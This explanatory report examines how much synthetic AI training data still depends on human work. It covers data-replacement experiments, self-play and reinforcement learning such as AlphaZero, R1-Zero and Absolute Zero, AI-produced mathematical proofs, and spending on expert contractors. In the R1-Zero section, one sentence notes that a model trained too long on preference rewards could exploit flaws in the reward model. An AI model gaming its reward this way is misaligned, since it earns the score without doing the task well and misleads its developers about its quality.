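In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) instead gradually withheld human data. They used four datasets for checking claims against a passage and four for answering questions about one. In an invented example, the passage states that an opened vial of insulin keeps for 28 days, so the claim that it keeps for two months should be labeled "refuted". They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write new claims and questions about the passages, along with the labels and answers. They then trained Llama 3 8B on sets of a fixed size, replacing more of the human examples with generated ones each time, and tested it on human-written examples.

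On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples made little difference, but replacing the last 10% caused a much larger drop in performance. Ashok and May looked more closely at this range with 5,000 training examples. A model trained on 125 human examples and 4,875 generated ones was reliably better than one trained on 5,000 generated examples.

They also estimated how many generated examples it would take to replace a human one. For training sets made only of generated examples, they fitted the curve

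y = a₀ + a₁ ln x

where x is the number of examples and y is the test score. They then added 200 human examples to a generated set. If the score rose to y*, the equivalent number of generated examples is

x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁)

For example, suppose the score rises by 1 point each time the generated set doubles. If 200 human examples added to 8,000 generated ones also raise it by 1 point, they are worth another 8,000 generated examples, or 40 each. If they raise it by 3 points, the generated set would have to double three times, to 64,000, and each human example is worth 280. A small error in the measured gain can therefore change the estimate a great deal. Dividing Ashok and May's figures by 200 gives the number of generated examples per human one:

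| Dataset | Task | Median | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 1 | −7 to 35 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 30 | 18 to 110 |
| WANLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 85 | 49 to 115 |
| FairytaleQA | Answering questions about children's stories | 185 | 76 to 4,066 |

The value for FEVER is negative because the score had almost stopped rising, so neither kind of example could add much. At the other extreme, the figures for FairytaleQA rely on extending the curve far beyond the data. Ashok and May take them as a sign that human examples may allow a level of performance that no number of generated examples can reach.

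Even so, human examples are not necessarily better value. On WANLI, a human example is worth paying for if it costs less than about 85 generated ones. By Lambert's prices, a human preference judgement costs at least 100 times as much as a generated one. If the same ratio applied here, generated examples would be better value on every dataset in the table except perhaps FairytaleQA.

It isn't clear what the human examples add. The generated examples were about as varied and often contained fewer duplicates, but their questions were longer and their text copied more wording from the passages. A few human examples may help the student model learn what the annotators' questions and labels look like, which would help on a test written by the same annotators. This can't be the whole explanation, because human examples also helped when the researchers trained on some claim-checking datasets and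 tested on another.

The training sets with no human examples still depended on human data, because people had written the passages and GPT-3.5's prompts included examples from the human training data. Ashok and May therefore measured the value of training a student directly on human examples when its teacher had already been prompted with some. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on most of the datasets, which would make its examples look better than they should.

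### Generating text without an outside teacher

Most synthetic pretraining data comes from a generator that has read far more than the student. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, largely removed this advantage. The researchers, from Apple and Stanford, worked with a fixed collection of web pages and a model trained only on that collection:

1. They find pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements its method.
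2. They take a model pretrained on the collection and train it further to write the second document of a pair, d₂, when given the first, d₁.
3. They give it documents from the collection and have it write new, related ones.
4. They train a new model from scratch on the original and generated documents together.

One source document was a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. The model used it to write an essay on espresso machines and a piece praising Café Lestat, whose baristas the post had called average. In the smallest experiment, 15.1% of the generated texts contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real documents.

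For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained one model on the human text alone, repeated about 20 times, and another on far more human text. All three models in each experiment trained on the same total number of tokens. The share of the possible gain that the generated text recovered is

(score with generated text − score with repetition) / (score with more human text − score with repetition)

| | 3 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 6 billion weights |
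|---|---|---|---|
| Human text available (tokens) | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Total training (tokens) | 200 billion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Average accuracy with repetition (%) | 47.66 | 55.35 | 58.29 |
| Gain from generated text (points) | 2.32 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| Gain from more human text (points) | 5.54 | 1.73 | 2.26 |
| Share recovered | 42% | 48% | 58% |

In the first experiment, the model with more human text had 20 times as much as the others. In the two larger experiments, that model had 482 billion tokens, nearly 10 times as much as the others, and was trained on them about twice. The repetition probably made little difference, since models trained once on 400 billion unique tokens had performed almost identically to models trained twice on 200 billion.

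The accuracy figures come from six question-answering benchmarks. The results are less favourable when the models predict ordinary web text. There, the generated text recovered about half of the gain in the first experiment, but only about a sixth and 30% in the two larger ones. A model can apparently get much of the benefit of new human text for answering questions and still miss much of what it would have learned from that text about how people write.

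The generated documents contain almost no information from outside the collection, so the gain must come mainly from using it better. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a related document only by inferring the concept c that the two share:

p(d₂ | d₁) = Σ p(d₂ | c) p(c | d₁)

with the sum taken over the possible concepts. The generated documents then spell out connections that the student would otherwise miss. The separation from outside models is not complete, because Yang and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find the related pairs. It wrote none of the text, but its sense of which documents are related came from its own training data.

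In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a teacher with 300 million weights generated text for a student of the same size. The teacher's loss on held-out text was 3.71 (lower is better). A student trained on equal amounts of human and generated text reached 3.44, while one trained on generated text alone reached only 4.07. The generated text was useful as an addition to the human text, as Kang and colleagues also found with rephrased web pages.

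*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reports much higher recovery than Yang and colleagues found. Its method, SynPro, rewrites a small human collection in several forms and repeatedly adjusts the generator to focus on what the student has not yet learned. When human text was limited to a tenth of the recommended amount, SynPro recovered 79% of the gain from unlimited new human text for a student with 400 million weights, 106% for one with 1.1 billion and 124% for one with 2 billion. The two larger students therefore did better than models trained on unlimited new human text.

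But SynPro's generators started from a version of OLMo 2 that had already been pretrained and post-trained, and models from Alibaba and Google helped to judge their output. Rewards for staying close to the source limit what these models can pass on from outside human data, but don't remove its influence. The advantage also varied by test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the largest student scored 47.3%, compared with 41.7% when trained on unlimited human text. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, it scored 53.9% compared with 56.5%, and the smaller students also scored lower than with unlimited human text.

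### Ancestry and replacement value

These experiments show that training sets with the same or nearly the same human sources can differ in how much they improve a model, which a record of those sources could not measure. The generated and retrieved aircraft images all go back to LAION-2B, but the generated images raised accuracy by 3.8 points and the retrieved ones by 17.8. In Ashok and May's study, 125 human examples made up 2.5% of the training set. Replacing them with examples generated from human passages made the student clearly worse, though it would hardly change the set's human ancestry.

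Even when replacing 90% of the human examples does little harm, the student may still depend on what people taught GPT-3.5. Measuring that dependence would require withholding the same material from the teacher, which Ashok and May did not do.

How much human data a synthetic dataset can replace also depends on the model being trained. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Qwen model learned most from text it had generated itself and least from text generated by models of other families. It learned more from a related model's text than from that of a larger model with different training.

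Most of these students had between 300 million and 8 billion weights, and larger ones may need less human text. Yang and colleagues' generated text recovered more of the gain in accuracy at 6 billion weights than at 3 billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports that larger students benefit more from generated text, although making the generator more capable eventually stops helping.

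Ashok and May saw the same pattern with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers, but current models are far better than any of the teachers tested, so the exchange rates from 2024 are probably out of date. In a newer experiment, *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) trained a small model to find the right stored instructions for an AI agent's task. The model's top ten results included 60.4% of the right instructions before training, 60.7% after training on real examples, 57.8% after training on generated ones and 58.6% after training on both. The test had only 75 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the problem persists.

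Researchers can establish how withholding human text affects the largest models only by pretraining the same model at least twice, with and without that text. One of Yang and colleagues' runs, for a model with 6 billion weights, took 265,000 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips.

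## Do self-play and reinforcement learning escape human supply?

Some researchers have tried to do without human data. Their clearest success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no records of human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

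### Learning chess from the rules

AlphaZero uses a neural network that starts with random weights. For any position, the network gives each move a probability pₐ and estimates the result of the game, v. Training runs in a loop:

1. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that it has seldom tried or that the network rates highly. How often it tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, πₐ.
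2. It chooses a move according to these probabilities, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brings the network's estimates closer to the result and to the probabilities from the search, and the improved network plays the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity to minimise is

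(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

The second term has the same form as the distillation loss of Hinton and colleagues, but the teacher is the network's own search. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better than the network alone.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program whose developers had built in much human chess knowledge. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero had also discovered the 12 most popular human openings during self-play.

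Silver and colleagues list the game knowledge they supplied: the rules, the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much the program experiments), and a limit on game length. People also designed the learning method and provided more than 5,000 specialised chips.

AlphaZero needed so little human input because a program that applies the rules of chess can generate any number of positions and score every finished game without error, with very little computation. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games never become too easy. Learning can start from random play because the program blocks illegal moves and even two random players will sometimes produce a winner. The rules already determine the best move in every position, and AlphaZero used computing power to work out some of what they imply.

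A language model with random weights could not start learning this way. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 20-token answer is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A checker would reject every attempt, and the model would never receive a reward to learn from. Pretraining on human text makes sensible answers common enough for the model to earn some rewards.

DeepSeek tried to improve a language model repeatedly through tree search, as AlphaZero did, but failed even though it started from a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and limiting how many the search explored could leave it stuck on poor solutions. It was also hard to train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

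### R1-Zero and the answer key

DeepSeek had more success with a simpler method. It trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning directly on the V3 base model, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question the model writes 16 answers. Software gives each one a reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

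Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Answers with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets an Aᵢ of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a correct answer, so the base model must already solve a fair number of the problems some of the time.

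R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer because it had begun to check its work and try alternatives, although no demonstrations had taught it to. R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond, by 75.8% to 71.5%, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%. R1's training had included demonstrations that people helped to edit, so these scores are consistent with DeepSeek's suspicion that human ways of reasoning can limit a model.

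Human work still entered the process at several points. V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says this material enabled the model to write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In DeepSeek's tests, the method barely improved the AIME scores of two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights.

People had also written most of the problems and many of the answers, though software generated some of the logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them, so the available checkers also limited what the model could practise.

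R1-Zero was a poor general assistant. It mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, and it scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 87.6% for R1. To improve on this, DeepSeek returned to demonstrations and preferences. It trained one reward model on 66,000 comparisons that V3 had made, and another on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, it used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

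### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the problems and the answer key. In their system, one language model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes the first two, and the Python interpreter runs the program to produce the output.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list, and the input is [1, 2, 3], so the output is 14. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

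- Predict the output from the program and the input.
- Find an input that gives 14. The list [3, 2, 1] is also correct, and Python confirms this by running the program.
- Write the program, given a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python tests the result on pairs that the model has not seen.

Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a task that it solves in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns

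1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

A task that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This keeps the tasks difficult but possible, much as an evenly matched opponent does for AlphaZero.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the model could have managed without it. They compared the result with models of the same size that other groups had trained on curated problems:

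| Model with 7 billion weights | Curated problems | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the highest average, though two models trained on curated mathematics problems did better in mathematics. The models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the differences between them do not come only from the training problems. Zhao and colleagues' training raised the general version's average from 39.8% to 46.8%, compared with 46.7% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

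The "zero" applies only to the problems and answers used in reinforcement learning. The model had already learned Python, English and mathematics in pretraining. The self-made tasks were about programs, yet the coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Those tasks can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so they probably made it better at using what it already knew.

The results also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points on average, while coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2. Training the model to invent better tasks, rather than prompting it for them, added just 1.4 points.

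| What people supplied | AlphaZero | R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | None, random weights | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | Pretraining of Qwen or Llama |
| Tasks | Rules of the game | Tens of thousands of problems | Three kinds of task and one trivial example |
| Source of correct answers | Rules of the game | Answer keys and software tests | The Python interpreter |
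| Demonstrations | None | None | None |

### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining put there, the resulting ability still comes from the pretraining text, most of which people wrote. A team that included several of the Absolute Zero researchers tested this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. For a model that succeeds with probability p in each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

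pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Its average over the two problems looks very different with one attempt and with 256:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem the trained one could.

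With that many attempts, a base model might have guessed some answers correctly. The researchers therefore read its solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. On two AIME problems, the base model was already likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced. However, a model distilled from R1 beat its base at any number of attempts, which suggests that a teacher can add something that this kind of training does not.

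But Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights, most of them trained for a fairly short time on standard problem sets. Their results leave open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would add ability beyond the base model's.

The measure also misses that a model can gain what is, for practical purposes, a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 44,000 attempts, so it would probably fail even with 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises its accuracy per step to 97%, it completes the long task 40% of the time.

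Several studies have found that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, after which it solved some problems that its starting version had failed in every attempt. That starting version had been distilled from R1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks when the problems form a curriculum.

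*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives the most useful account of when this happens, because the researchers pretrained their own models on artificial problems and so knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning improved results even when the models had 128 attempts per problem, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. It could also extend a skill to a different kind of context, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

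### When random rewards help

Much of an apparent gain can come from the starting model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

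A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have another source. Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token at 0.90 can rise without restriction, because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in program code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

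Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to recall stored answers instead of working them out.

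*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt wording, so leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change their scores before training. Part of any gain from training may therefore come from the model learning the expected format.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found the effect of clipping too small to matter and saw gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2 on identical answers with random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Another test used strings of random tokens as questions, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. This fits the idea that a model can have an ability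 it doesn't show until a prompt and some training bring it out.

These findings weaken the evidence from Absolute Zero, whose largest gains were on Qwen models and whose tests included MATH-500. They are less of a problem for DeepSeek's R1, which solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025. That exam took place after R1's training, so R1 cannot have memorised the answers.

The evidence suggests that short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Longer training on suitable problems can add abilities, but in all these language experiments the training had to start from a pretrained model.

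### Mathematics in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

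AI had settled other open problems earlier in the year. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

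These results go beyond the human record. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so Claude cannot have copied or rephrased a proof from its training data. Computing power alone cannot explain such discoveries either. By July an AI model had also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. The model must therefore have narrowed the search to promising candidates.

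But a new result can still depend on human work. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann Hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians developed the concepts needed to prove it. Claude learned mathematics from a training process that began with human writing. Alpöge also guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

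The checking relied on people too. They built the small program at the core of Lean, which is separate from the model and tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The program can establish that a proof is valid for a formal statement, but whether that statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis depends on how someone has defined complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. Hundreds of volunteers have written such definitions, along with proofs of known theorems, in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

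An AlphaZero for mathematics would start with random weights and a set of axioms. The closest attempt is probably Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024. It learns to invent conjectures and prove them, starting from axioms alone, but the researchers tested it only on basic logic, arithmetic and group theory. No such system has reached research mathematics without human text.

### Beyond the human-quality ceiling

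If models can now produce better mathematics than any in their training data, human data might soon matter much less. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility. It asks whether, once AI systems have taken over AI research, a data shortage could stop them from improving their own software at an accelerating pace.

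Forethought argues that efforts to improve training data have so far relied on skill that people already have or have built into their products. Developers filter good pages from the web, pay experts to demonstrate their work and turn existing software into exercises for reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Forethought calls the best data obtainable in this way the "human-quality ceiling".

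To go beyond what it can extract from human data, AI has to construct better data itself. It might think for a long time about a problem and train on the result, or build exercises that require better software than any in existence. According to the article, this should be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

Today's models learned current AI methods from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists for it, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough, because models need far more examples than people do.

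Forethought nevertheless expects these problems to slow progress but not stop it. If every improvement above the ceiling takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each can still take less time than the one before. The author would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. The effect could be small, because data in many fields has already come close to the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed.

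The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the extra difficulty stays about the same. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months if human data were still available:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human data | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Each takes 1.5 times as long | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| They take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

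In the last row, progress continues but no longer accelerates. The difficulty could grow like this if more advanced work is harder to check. Human work supplies both examples and a standard for judging new ones. In chess the rules can replace that standard, and in mathematics Lean largely can. No comparable checker exists for choosing a promising research direction or writing a good policy, and a model that judges such work may reward the wrong thing. DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards because of this problem.

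Forethought's partial answer is that, in AI research, a company can test an idea by measuring whether the resulting model is better. But such tests can be slow and expensive, and they don't reveal flaws that nobody thought to measure. The mathematical results of 2026 support the claim that AI can construct data above the human ceiling, but they come from a field where checking is unusually reliable, so they can't show how quickly AI could do the same elsewhere.

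## By how much does the label "synthetic" overstate independence from human data?

If a developer calls 60% of a training set synthetic, the other 40% is the direct human share, the fraction of tokens that people wrote. The label can leave the impression that people supplied only 40% of what the model learned from, but two other measures may give quite different figures for the same data. Human ancestry is the fraction of the training set attributable to human work after tracing the sources of the generated part. Replacement value is the change in performance when researchers replace human data with generated data.

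| Measure | Question | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct human share | How much of the text did people write? | A count of tokens by source |
| Human ancestry | How much of the text goes back to people's work? | Every source's own sources, and a rule for dividing the credit |
| Replacement value | How much worse would the model be without the human data? | At least two training runs |

A pipeline made the insulin question and answer from a nurse's web page, so their direct human share is zero but their human ancestry is close to 100%. The replacement value of the nurse's page depends on the rest of the training data. If a thousand other pages also give 28 days, a developer could delete hers without any loss, but if hers is the only one, the student model would never learn the number after the deletion.

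The direct human share depends on which stage of training one counts, though it seems the most objective of the three. Nvidia's figure of over 98% synthetic for Nemotron-4 340B covers only the data used to align the model. If that data consisted of a million examples of 1,000 tokens each, the pretraining text had 9,000 times as many tokens, and including the alignment data would hardly change the human share for training as a whole.

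The replacement value of human data also varies with the setup. In Ashok and May's experiments, replacing the last 10% of the human examples mattered much more than replacing the first 90%, and withholding the same material from the teacher model too might have changed the result again.

### Following the credit upstream

To calculate human ancestry, let dᵢ be the direct human share of dataset i, and let Wᵢⱼ be the share of the credit for dataset i that goes to upstream source j. A source can be another dataset or a teacher model, which stands for everything its developers used to train it. The human ancestry of dataset i is then

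hᵢ = dᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ

or, for all the datasets together, h = d + Wh.

Suppose first that all the credit ends in human text. Each dataset's direct human share and the credit it passes upstream then add up to 1:

dᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ = 1

The oldest datasets have no upstream sources, so people wrote all of them and their ancestry, h, is 1. A dataset made from these has an ancestry of dᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × 1, which is also 1. The same applies to every later generation, so h is 1 for every dataset. This measure therefore cannot distinguish Alpaca, SYNTH and a scanned novel, which would all be 100% human.

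The measure becomes informative only if some of the credit can end outside human text, for example with a verifier or with the computation that produced a result. If cᵢ is that part of the credit, the condition becomes

dᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ + cᵢ = 1

In an invented example, a student trains on 40% human and 60% generated text. A teacher wrote the generated part, and a checker selected the correct answers. Someone decides that the checker deserves 30% of the credit for this part and the teacher 70%, and that the teacher is itself 90% human-derived. The student's training data then has a human ancestry of

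h = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.778

or about 78%. The label "60% synthetic" suggests that 60% of the data is independent of people, while by this calculation only 22% is. The label overstates the data's independence by 38 percentage points. Changing the checker's credit changes the result a great deal:

| Checker's share of the credit for the generated part | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
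| Human ancestry of the training set | 94% | 89% | 78% | 67% | 56% | 40% |
| Overstatement of independence (percentage points) | 54 | 49 | 38 | 27 | 16 | 0 |

No experiment can settle which column is right, because the teacher and the checker depend on each other. Suppose the student's score rises by 10 points when it trains on the selected answers and not at all when it trains on the teacher's unselected answers. The checker has nothing to select without a teacher, so removing either one loses all 10 points, and either could be given full credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. It would give each of them half the credit, making the training set 67% human-derived. Dividing the credit by quantity of information would instead give the checker almost nothing, because a pass-or-fail verdict holds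 so little, and the human-derived share would be about 94%.

The checker may also depend on human data. If it compares answers with a key that people wrote, its 30% traces back to them and the total rises from 78% to 96%.

Over several generations, human ancestry can fall sharply even though the original human data remains just as necessary. Suppose each model in a series trains on the mix in the example and then teaches the next, and the checker always gets 30% of the credit for the generated part. If the first teacher learned only from human text, the ancestry of the successive training sets is 82%, 74% and 71%, and it eventually levels off at 69%. If the developers leave out the 40% of human text, it falls to 70%, 49%, 34%, 24% and 17%. The figure falls because people assign some of the credit to checkers in each generation, but the fifth model in the second series still could not exist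 without the first teacher, which could not exist without the human text.

### Existing stock and continuing supply

All three measures describe data that already exists. A developer planning the next model also needs to know how much new human work it will require, because a model can depend heavily on past human work but need very little new work.

The existing stock of human data consists of the web pages, books, programs, labels and answer keys that developers have collected. Developers can have a model rewrite this stock repeatedly without any new human writing. Magpie, which generates data by giving an assistant model an empty user turn, depends on the stock because that model was trained on it, but it needs no new human data. AlphaZero needed no human games, old or new.

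The continuing supply is new human work. Some of it provides facts too recent to be in the stock. If the manufacturer changes how long an opened vial of insulin keeps, rewriting the nurse's old page only repeats the old answer. Other work records things people know but have seldom written down, such as how an experienced accountant spots a suspicious entry or what a particular bank expects in a financial model.

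The replacement experiments withhold existing human data, so they measure dependence on that data. Developers' spending is better evidence of whether they still need new human data. A company that could get the same results from the data it already has would have little reason to hire lawyers and doctors to produce more.

### What developers still buy from people

Mercor is one of several companies that recruit specialists to write tasks for AI models and grade the answers. Its financial documents show that gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of the revenue came from the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run (Weinberg and Hornstein, *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). By July, Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring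 revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

The work is very different from the cheap labelling of earlier years. In October, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Contractors receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue, or roughly $400 million for the first half of the year, according to a Chinese-language account of the company's finances by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

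In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He writes that more than five million experts in its network are being paid to train models. Dividing $400 million among five million people gives $80 each for six months, so most of them can't have done much paid work. The revenue is a better guide to demand than the size of the network.

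Foody also argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Professional work, he says, requires knowledge of how to do a task and how a specific company does it, and no model inherently has either. He sells access to such knowledge, so his forecast deserves some caution. The purchases are stronger evidence because the buyers have the best models available for generating data.

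Those companies are also buying training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, where a model practises tasks and software scores the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related costs, including environments, in the billions of dollars. In its newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Mercor bought an environment builder, Deeptune, in July 2026. Foody says Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

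Environments complicate the distinction between stock and supply. Building one takes skilled people, but a model can then practise in it many times without further human work. 茄子 reports that some researchers think environments may replace human feedback for certain tasks, and that Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors remain Mercor's main cost, their share of its revenue would fall from about two thirds to less than half, though total payments to them could still grow.

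Some of this human work accounts for only a tiny share of the tokens. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model attempts one reinforcement learning task 64 times per training run, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. If developers use the task in five runs, the attempts total 160 million tokens. A person's instructions and scoring rules for the task might take 2,000 tokens, so the direct human share would be about one token in 80,000.

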